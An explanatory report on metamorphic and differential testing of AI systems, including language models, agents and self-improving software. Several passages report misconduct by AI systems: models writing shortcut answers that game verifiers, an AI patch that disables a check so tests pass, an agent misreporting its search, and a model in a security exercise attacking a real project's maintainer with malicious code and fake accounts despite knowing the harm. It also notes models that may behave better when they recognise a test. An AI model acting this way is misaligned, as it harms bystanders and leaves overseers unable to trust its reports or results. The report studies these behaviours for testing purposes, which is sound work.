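Eniser and colleagues tested trained policies in three games, making states easier by removing cars from a highway, lowering the ground beneath a moon lander, or smoothing the terrain in front of a two-legged robot. The highway game was small enough for them to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. On average, the policy failed more often than necessary from 588.7 of the tested states, and the method found 553.2 (94%) of these. In the moon-lander game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have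 produced at least as many false alarms as true ones. The robot's policy earned about the highest possible reward, but the method still found about 13 avoidable falls.

Chance events complicate the comparison. In the highway game, cars enter and leave at random, so a policy may get through heavy traffic and crash in light traffic just by luck. One solution is to fix the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events, so that the policy faces the same events in both runs. However, a failure that was avoidable under one seed isn't necessarily a mistake. A driver who brakes because a car might pull out may be hit from behind when none does, but braking may still have been the best decision on average.

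A tester can also estimate failure rates over many runs instead of fixing the seed. Eniser and colleagues ran the policy 50 times from each state and compared each tested state with up to 500 harder ones, which could take 25,000 runs per tested state. With so many rough estimates, a harder state may look safer by luck, causing a false alarm. They left better statistical bounds to future work. Fixing the seed took much less computation and usually gave the same result. In the moon-lander game, 98% of the faults found with a fixed seed also counted as faults when they compared failure rates.

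They also tried a rule that compared moves instead of results, requiring the policy to make the same move in the easier state as in the harder state from which it had succeeded. With fixed seeds in the highway game, this rule correctly identified 40.3 of 79.8 avoidable failures, while comparing results identified 71.2. It can also raise false alarms, because a different move may work just as well.

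Comparing results improves the mirror test too. A state and its mirror image are equally hard, so each is a relaxation of the other. If a policy returns the ball from only one of them, its failure from the other was avoidable, whatever moves it chose. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Two descriptions of the same task should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, regardless of the steps the agent takes. But the final states also match if the agent books nothing in either case, so a match doesn't show that the agent completed the task.

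The highway method has the same weakness. A policy that always crashes never succeeds from a harder state, so the tester finds no avoidable failures. A gate that selects the version with fewer detected faults would select this policy over one that drives well, so the gate must also count successes.

Gimitest, an open-source tool built by Gross and colleagues, makes such tests easier to run. Most game simulators have one function that starts an episode and another that advances it by one step. Gimitest lets testers add their own code before and after these functions to change the state, check the policy's behavior and record what happened. Its developers used it to apply Eniser and colleagues' method to Cart Pole, a game in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They made states easier by bringing the pole closer to vertical, and found more than 100 cases in which the policy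 balanced the pole from the original state but dropped it from the easier one.

Even in this relation, a smaller angle doesn't guarantee an easier case. A pole that leans right while swinging back to the left may be easier to save than an upright pole with the same leftward swing. Failing to save the upright pole still counts as avoidable if some policy could have saved it, but the smaller angle alone doesn't prove that. Gimitest relies on the tester to supply a valid relation. It also can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied it with outside simulators such as CARLA, which simulates driving.

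### Who supplies the relations?

Tappler and colleagues point out that people generally have to write metamorphic relations by hand. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, note that this is difficult when the inputs have no obvious symmetry or when nobody knows how the system should behave. This difficulty often arises with an agent that is still discovering its objective.

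Testers can get some help from general patterns. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes one in which the follow-up output must be a subset of the original output. For example, if a program finds a lesion when given part of a medical scan, it should also find it when given the whole scan. The tester must still decide whether a pattern fits the task.

Software can also generate relations. *GenMorph* (2023) searches for relations that raise few false alarms and miss few faults. For 18 of 23 methods (small units of program code), it found relations that caught more than 20% of artificial faults. But counting false alarms requires examples of behavior that somebody accepts as correct. If an agent used its incumbent's behavior as those examples, the relations could preserve the incumbent's mistakes.

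*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for easier and harder states in planning problems. Its tests found faults much faster than existing methods, which search for better solutions, and combining the two almost always worked best. The method requires a formal model of the problem, including its goal, so it doesn't help an agent discover what the goal should be.

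A relation can also become wrong as the agent learns. Suppose that early on, Weng's Breakout agent had written a relation requiring the policy to make the same move whenever the ball and paddle have the same positions and speeds, no matter how long ago it last scored. This is reasonable if the task is only to return the ball. But the agent's later rule of aiming off-center after a long time without points violates the relation by design, yet raised the score.

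The mirror relation could fail in the same way. If the new rule always shifted the paddle to the right, the policy would no longer be symmetric, even though shifting left might have worked equally well. The game would still be symmetric, so the tester could still compare results from mirrored states. A relation about how hard a state is can therefore remain valid after a relation about how to play has failed.

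Metamorphic relations can still become wrong if the objective changes. For example, removing a car from the highway makes a crash easier to avoid. But if the agent learns that success also means overtaking as many cars as possible, removing a car may lower the best achievable score, so a lower score after the removal no longer shows a mistake.

When a promising candidate violates a relation, the violation alone doesn't show whether the candidate or the relation is at fault. If the agent can drop any relation that its candidate violates, the relations are no better than the agent's other self-authored tests. If nobody can drop a relation, an outdated one can block improvements indefinitely. As a compromise, people could control the relations that follow from the rules of the game, while the agent proposes others about good play. Violating one of the agent's own relations would then lead to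 a closer check instead of automatic rejection. In the Breakout case, that check could be a few hidden games played with and without the off-center aim. A clearly higher score with the off-center aim would show that the relation was out of date.

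## What has metamorphic testing found in machine-learning systems?

Researchers have tested machine-learning systems with metamorphic relations since at least 2008. They can count violations in any of these studies, but fewer studies report how many violations were false alarms or how many faults the relations missed. This is because identifying false alarms takes human review, and counting missed faults takes planted bugs or known answers.

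### Early results

The earliest work tested classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples how to sort new items into categories. In 2008, Christian Murphy and colleagues listed metamorphic relations for classifiers, which pair a change to the training data with its expected effect. Shuffling the examples, for instance, should usually make no difference. In 2011, Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues applied such relations to two classifiers in Weka, a popular open-source collection, and found real faults in one of them. They also planted bugs and showed that accuracy on held-out examples, the usual measure of a classifier, was not enough to expose them. In 2018, Anurag Dwarakanath and colleagues planted bugs in two image classifiers, and their relations caught 71%. Planting the bugs let them count the 29% they missed, although real bugs may be harder or easier to catch. Xie and others later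 extended the approach to clustering programs, which group items without any labels.

Testers used these relations to find errors in code, and later used others to find errors in what a system had learned. *DeepTest*, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues published in 2018, added rain, fog and blur to road images and checked that a neural network's steering angle stayed almost the same. It exposed thousands of wrong steering decisions in three networks. The tester has to choose how much the angle may change, since a wide margin hides faults and a narrow one raises false alarms. In 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun found that adding random points outside the driving area to a laser scan could make Baidu's self-driving software miss obstacles inside that area.

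In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published *CheckList*, a method for testing language software. One of its tests changes a person's name in a review and checks whether the program still rates the review as equally positive. A team that had already tested its commercial product extensively found new bugs with *CheckList*. Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg later had a language model propose such tests for people to choose from.

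In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested systems that people cannot grade, either because the systems are better than any person or because nobody knows the truth yet. A chess engine far stronger than any human valued equivalent positions differently. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the criminal record. In 2024, Paleka and other researchers tested forecasts of real events and found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can be measured immediately, so it could serve as an early substitute for accuracy scores that arrive months later, at least among models not trained to be consistent.

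### Half a million tests of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured violations, misses and false alarms together. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They automated 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now several generations old. Each test compared a model's answers to an original text and an altered version of it. Most relations require the answer to stay the same, for example after a paraphrase, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require it to change in a particular way.

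On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. A low rate can mean that a relation is easy to satisfy. For example, in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two relations required only that the model not call a certain pair of sentences contradictory. The models almost never violated them, although 27% of their original answers in those tests were wrong.

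The researchers knew which original answers were wrong because the texts came with human labels. Across all relations, the results were:

| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

About 37% of the original answers were wrong, and the relations flagged roughly a quarter of those. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the original text wrong often gives a similar wrong answer to the altered text. They also caution that the labels cover only the original answers, so when the original answer is right, a violation probably means the model got the altered text wrong. Such a fault is real, and a test using only the labels would have missed it.

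These totals make violations look somewhat more common when the original answer is wrong (10 of 37, or 27%) than when it is right (11 of 64, or 17%). But the four tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and within each task the gap nearly disappears. The shares below follow from the published results for each task:

| Task | Violations when the original answer was right | Violations when it was wrong |
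|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 12% | 13% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 18% | 21% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 27% | 28% |
| Naming the relation between two people or things | 31% | 34% |

A pass is therefore almost no evidence that an individual answer is correct. In question answering, 24% of all original answers were wrong, and so were 24% of those that passed. The last row is less reliable than the others because the labels accept only one relation where several may be correct.

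The violation rate of a whole model was more informative. GPT-4 violated the relations in 14% of tests, Llama 3 in 18% and Hermes 2 in 21%. GPT-4 also gave the fewest wrong original answers (26%, against 36% for each of the others). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits a proposal in *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) to run a set of relations whenever a model, its instructions or its conditions of use change, and watch for a rise in the violation rate. False alarms matter less in such a comparison if they affect both versions equally, but an agent that starts giving longer answers, for example, might trigger more of them without getting worse.

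### How many violations were false alarms?

The researchers reviewed a sample of the violations by hand to find out how many were real faults. According to the results section of their 2025 study, 62% of the reviewed violations were real faults (true positives), so about 38% were false alarms. The introduction gives an "average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which also refers to true positives, although FP normally stands for "false positive". The two sections also give different sample sizes, with 937 violations in the introduction and 967 in the results.

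The 38% is the share of alarms that were false, which differs from a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. If the 38% held for all violations, 100 tests would produce about 11 real faults and 7 false alarms. This estimate is rough because the reviewers took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations counted no more than one with a few dozen.

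Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report in *LLMORPH* that the share of false alarms varied around the average from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. In one example of a real fault, their tool showed GPT-4o a sentence saying that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, then asked what features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" after the tool added some extra spaces.

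The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a different answer to the altered question is not necessarily a fault. Other false alarms came from a second, smaller language model that the tool used to judge whether two answers meant the same. This model sometimes failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the text gave no answer. It also treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles I and Charles II were related, although both can be correct. These comparison errors did not occur when the model being tested had to choose from three fixed labels.

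Repeating a test does not reliably remove false alarms. The researchers reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Among the failures they had reviewed by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. False alarms from badly altered texts were the most persistent, at 46%, because the same bad text went into every run. A gate that counted only tests that failed all ten times would miss most of the real faults and keep nearly half of these false alarms.

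A better remedy is to alter the text in a way that cannot change its meaning. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) start with reasoning problems that already have a version in formal logic. They change the logical formula by a rule guaranteed to preserve its truth, then translate the result into English. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A program that only swaps words might replace "car" with "vehicle" and break the argument, since a vehicle with four wheels need not be a car. Zhou and colleagues designed 20 types of relation, tested six language models on 3,091 pairs of problems and found many inconsistent answers. In a sample they audited, few of the reported faults were false alarms. The translation into English can still introduce errors, and the method works only for problems that somebody can write in formal logic.

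### Answers that only list the examples

In the studies so far, the tester altered the input and asked the model again. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ask the model only once, then test its answer on an altered problem. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing.

One study used logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains, their cars and their directions, and must write a general rule that explains why some go east and others west. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A genuine rule would be "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also answer "train0 goes east", which is true but doesn't explain why. The ordinary checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so it accepts both answers.

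The new test renames the trains and cars and leaves everything else unchanged. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still works. The answer "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name anymore. In symbols, let T be the puzzle, Φ(T) the same puzzle with new names, and H the model's answer. H is a shortcut if

H is correct on T, but not on Φ(T).

The renaming leaves colors, lengths and other properties unchanged, so it cannot cause a false alarm for a rule that mentions only those properties. Unlike paraphrasing, it doesn't require judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

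Each model tried 1,000 puzzles, of which 250 were in the hardest group. The table gives results for six model settings:

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts in the hardest puzzles | Shortcuts in all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
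| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |

For GPT-5-mini at high effort, the counts for the separate difficulty groups add up to 83, not 84. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. More effort increased the number of shortcuts, but it also raised the share of genuine solutions. The ordinary checker could not tell shortcuts from genuine solutions. On the hardest puzzles at high effort, it accepted about 169 answers, and 59 of them (35%) were shortcuts. For GPT-5-nano, the share was about 96%.

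Some shortcuts were easy to spot, such as a list of ten eastbound trains. Others, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1", named particular cars but looked like general rules, so a person skimming the answers might accept them.

Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones. None of the models trained without it produced a shortcut. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained this way also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which received more of this training, produced 13.

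A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker with renamed objects. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout. In the first copy, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed-object score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. Since the two runs differed only in the checker, the ordinary checker caused the shortcuts.

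The near-zero gap does not rule out other shortcuts. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full list of colors and lengths instead of its name. That answer would still pass after the renaming but explain nothing, and a tester would need new trains to expose it. The experiment covered only one kind of puzzle and one 7-billion-parameter model, so it does not show that a similar check would work as well for other tasks or larger models.

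### Agents that carry out tasks

*ReliabilityBench* covers 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. It compares agents' final states rather than their steps. It rewords each task at two levels. Light rewording replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. Medium rewording adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the task.

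Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of 160 attempts with the original wording and 88.1% with medium rewording, a drop of 14 attempts. The completion rate for agents based on GPT-4o fell from 95% to about 89%. Not every added failure is a clear violation, because a task with a correction in the middle is arguably harder than the original. In half of the attempts, the benchmark also made some of the agents' tools fail, which lowered the pass rates at every level of rewording.

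The benchmark counted these failures using a check that programmers had written for each task, such as whether a flight was confirmed in the right passenger's name. These checks are a trusted oracle, so the figures do not show how many of the failures a comparison of final states alone would have caught.

### A metamorphic test of conduct

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into a set of practice computers. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise.

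Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model attacked because it had misunderstood the facts. They restarted the task from just before the model submitted the code. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full record with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account existed long before the exercise, that the agent was on the live internet, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

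The attack rate did not fall when the summary included all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least 89%, with 95% confidence.

The experiment is structured like a metamorphic test. The source input is the summary without clarifications, the follow-up input is the same summary with them, and the output is how often the model attacks. An attack that is acceptable only because its target is simulated becomes unacceptable once the target is known to be real, so the attack rate should fall sharply as the clarifications accumulate, unless it was already near zero. A tester can require this drop without knowing how the model should have solved the exercise, or even whether the attack was reasonable given the original summary. Someone must still judge that harming a real bystander is wrong, just as someone must know that a paraphrase should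 not change an answer.

The result also depends on what the tester changes. When the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model responded far more to this direct order than to facts that should have led it to the same conclusion, such as the clarification that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets. A tester who had tried only the direct order might have concluded that the model usually avoids attacking bystanders.

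A second comparison used the model's own answers as the standard. Starting from the same edited summaries, the researchers either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet it attacked just as often when it continued the task. An agent whose actions conflict with its answers has failed by its own standard, so the tester doesn't need a separate standard. The result depends on how the question is worded, however. Six of seven models often attacked in cases where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear conflict.

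Several features of the replays could have affected the attack rate. The edited summary still listed the malicious code change among its next steps, so it contained both a plan to attack and reasons not to. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, and they used another AI model to classify the runs. These features were present at every level of clarification, so they don't easily explain why the rate stayed the same as clarifications were added.

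A low attack rate is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended). In a separate evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in such a test in only 2%. Newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1% of runs and raised that possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference in attack rates came from the newer models being safer and how much from their being better at recognizing tests.

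## When does disagreement between versions reveal a regression?

Differential testing compares several systems' answers to the same input, whereas a metamorphic relation compares one system's answers to related inputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used it on compilers. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and ran the results. They kept a case for inspection whenever the outputs differed or only some versions crashed, so they didn't have to work out what any of the programs should print.

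The method found errors that few people would have thought to test for. One compiler could not read numbers with too many leading zeros, such as 0x000001, and another rejected the legal expression 1==1==1. Sheridan (2007), in *Practical Testing*, also compared compilers' outputs and found eighteen bugs in the widely used GNU C compiler and a dozen in its versions for ARM processors.

Compilers suit this method because they share a specification. If the C standard allows a program only one output, and one compiler's version prints 7 while another's prints 8, at least one compiler is wrong. But the standard leaves some choices open, so two compilers can also differ and both be right. To filter out these false alarms, McKeeman's team regenerated each suspicious program with a check around every arithmetic operation. If the program broke the standard's rules, they discarded the case.

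A disagreement doesn't show which compiler is wrong. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, recalls a case in which six compilers split three to three. Cuoq also discusses programs that all the compilers get wrong in the same way, an error that comparing them cannot detect.

### Progress, regression or neither

A self-improving agent's incumbent and candidate usually have no such standard in common, and the candidate is supposed to behave differently. Suppose an agent rewrites the van planner, and the old and new planners return different rounds for three lists of addresses:

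| Address list | Old round | New round | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 km | 219 km | Regression |
| B | 187 km | 181 km | Progress |
| C | 164 km, clockwise | 164 km, counterclockwise | Harmless alternative |

A tester who compares only the order of the stops will find three disagreements but can't tell them apart without also comparing the lengths.

The number of disagreements does limit how much worse the candidate can be. Let d be the share of inputs on which the two versions give different answers. Let g be the share on which only the candidate is right, and l the share on which only the incumbent is right. The candidate's accuracy then differs from the incumbent's by g − l. Both kinds of input are disagreements, so g + l ≤ d, and therefore

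−d ≤ g − l ≤ d.

If two versions of a program that sorts emails disagree on 2% of them, the new version is at most 2 percentage points less accurate on those emails. Calculating this limit requires no correct labels. If they disagree on 30%, the new version could be anywhere from 30 points worse to 30 points better. If two versions of a game-playing agent disagree on 2% of moves, their win rates can differ by more than 2 points, because one different move can lose the game.

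Comparing how the versions work, instead of what they return, produces more disagreements. Patel and Hierons describe a technique that compares records of how the old and new versions of a program ran. A difference can point to a fault, but one will also appear when the new version reaches the same answer by a better method.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Some engineers of safety-critical software once argued that they could check two separately written programs against each other. They assumed that the programs were unlikely to contain the same mistake, so any output on which both agreed must be correct.

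In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

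Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0.

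The 1,255 cases somewhat overstate the problem for differential testing, because two programs that fail on the same input may return different wrong outputs, which a comparison would still flag.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points, which can be much larger than the circle they needed, the smallest one that contains the points.

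Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The result was similar for pairs from different coding tools.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. Across 71 models, the two wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in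 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Some of the remaining similarity may come from errors in the answer keys, since two accurate models will agree on the right answer when the key is wrong.

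On a different task, forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

To see what shared errors do to a comparison, suppose that the incumbent and the candidate each err on 10% of 1,000 inputs, and that half of those errors are identical:

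| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 850 | 50 |
| Incumbent wrong | 50 | 50, with the same wrong answer |

If two versions each make errors on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and they give the same wrong output on 50 of those, they disagree on 100 inputs. Settling every disagreement correctly would still leave the 50 shared errors, so comparing the versions cannot expose half of each version's errors. The versions are also equally accurate, despite disagreeing on a tenth of the inputs.

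Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for claims that are either true or false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two error rates on false claims and ρ the correlation between the errors. The share of false claims that both models accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

and the share of the more accurate model's errors that disagreement exposes is

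C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose two versions of an agent each get 10% of yes/no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of decisions, and they disagree on 90% of the new version's errors. If both are instead wrong on 5% of decisions, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44, they disagree on only 50% of the new version's errors.

The formula also explains why choosing models from different families may help little. Choosing a more accurate partner can help more than choosing a less similar one. Gorbett and colleagues analyzed 15 models using their internal activity instead of their written answers. In one analysis, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another way of reading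 the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A metamorphic relation can reveal some errors that comparing versions misses. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", a tester can tell that they share an error without working out which statement is true. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers agree with each other and satisfy the relation, so neither check detects the error.

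### A candidate inherits its parent's mistakes

A candidate's agreement with the incumbent is especially weak evidence that their answer is right, because the agent usually makes the candidate by editing the incumbent. A rewrite that changes one rule of a policy keeps all the other rules, along with their mistakes. In a comparable case from Kim and colleagues' data, a version of Meta's Llama model that can process images was based on an earlier text-only version, and when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

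Inherited errors do much less harm when the question is only whether the candidate got worse, because an answer that was already wrong is not a regression. If each version is deterministic, every wrong answer that replaces a right one shows up as a disagreement. The comparison can still miss regressions on untested inputs or in qualities nobody compared, such as speed. But its main weakness as a gate is false alarms. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a gate that treated every disagreement as a regression would count the candidate's 50 improvements against it.

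An inherited error can last a long time, because comparing parent and child will not reveal it until a candidate happens to correct it. The correction will then look just like a possible regression.

### Patches that passed their tests

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measures how often a difference in behavior points to a real fault. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems in open-source Python software. An AI tool writes a patch for each problem, and the benchmark counts the patch as correct if it passes selected tests written by the software's developers. Wang and colleagues compared each passing patch from three tools with the developers' own patch for the same problem.

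The program PatchDiff finds functions that two patches affect and asks a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It searches for disagreements instead of relying on random inputs to produce them. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar tool, DeepXplore, that searches for images on which several neural networks give different answers.

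In one case, a mathematics program crashed when a user created a point in a certain mode, because it wrongly reported that the point had imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected how the program recognizes imaginary numbers, but the AI tool's patch turned the check off in that mode. The patch stopped the crash and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also made the program accept points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that tried to create such a point.

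PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong. The other 55 included patches whose correctness was unclear because the problem description was vague. A gate that rejected every patch with a difference would have stopped those 22 and up to 55 acceptable ones.

Ordinary tests had missed these faults, so the comparison was useful despite the many doubtful alarms. The wrong patches, together with the benchmark's failure to run all of the developers' tests, had inflated the tools' success rates by about six percentage points. But PatchDiff had a trusted reference, the patch the developers had accepted. When the reference is an incumbent version that makes mistakes, some disagreements will be corrections of those mistakes, so the share of false alarms may be higher.

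### Replaying recorded cases

An agent that investigates computer failures cannot easily repeat an investigation once the failure is over. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes recording each investigation and replaying it with a new version of the agent. The record contains every tool result, the agent's stated reasons, and its final diagnosis. During the replay, the new version receives the recorded tool results instead of contacting real systems. A report then shows whether the new version drew the same conclusions at each step and reached the same diagnosis.

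In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent investigates a database that users cannot reach. It finds that address lookup works, discovers that one of three machines is not accepting connections, and traces the problem to a lack of memory. A company could replay dozens of such cases before adopting a new model, at no risk to its systems. Vispute and Kadam plan a trial with 50 incidents but report no results yet.

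Replaying a recorded case works best when the new version requests the same information as the old one. A better agent might check the machine's temperature, but the record won't contain that reading if the old agent never requested it. Forcing the new version to follow the old steps would hide this improvement. Vispute and Kadam also describe replaying a case on live systems, where the new version can request other information, but those systems have changed since the failure. Even if both versions reach the same diagnosis, both may be wrong. Replay also doesn't determine whether the old behavior should be preserved.

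The recorded reasons need checking too. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported searching one region when its request named another. They therefore have separate programs record the requests in files that the agent cannot change.

### A compiler that reproduces itself

Sometimes two builds of the same program can check each other. The AI-written compiler in Monperrus's operating system project is written in the language that it compiles, so it can compile itself. The check works as follows:

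1. An existing, human-written compiler translates the new compiler's source code. The result is stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code. The result is stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates it once more. The result is stage 3.
4. The check passes if stages 2 and 3 are identical, byte for byte.

Stages 1 and 2 may contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source code, so they should produce identical output from the same input. If the new compiler mistranslates part of itself, stage 2 may behave differently from stage 1, and stage 3 will then differ from stage 2. This is called a fixed-point check because recompiling the compiler's source code changes nothing. It needs no list of expected outputs and no outside reference after step 1.

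A compiler can pass this check and still mistranslate instructions that its own source code doesn't use. In Monperrus's project, the tool that turns the compiler's output into machine code mishandled one command for storing large numbers. The test programs for the compiler and its companion tools never used that command, so the fault appeared only when the agent tried to start the whole operating system, which did.

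Errors can also cancel out. Another fault made programs calculate the wrong positions for items in a list. A program that both wrote and read a list used the same wrong positions each time, so it got its data back and passed the test. The fault surfaced when a program had to read a list that Linux had written. The agent ran the finished fixed-point script only twice, and the check passed both times, so the project provides little evidence of how many faults such a check catches.

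The check also applies only narrowly to self-improvement, because an agent that writes its own successor is supposed to produce something different, whereas a compiler should produce the same result from the same source code.

### Settling a disagreement

A person can often decide which of two answers is better, especially if the difference is small and concrete. McKeeman's team therefore shortened each test to the smallest program that still showed the disagreement. PatchDiff's tests similarly help reviewers by showing exactly how two patches behave differently.

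At five minutes per case, a person would need more than eight hours to review the 100 disagreements in the earlier example. Reviewing a random sample of 20 would take 100 minutes. If the candidate wins 12 of those and loses 8, a paired statistical test can show whether luck could easily explain the result. People may also ignore the reported disagreements. McKeeman reports that developers who already had many known bugs resented getting more reports from random tests and replied, "Nobody would do that." When the task is to judge research or to play a game better than any human, the reviewer may not know which answer is better.

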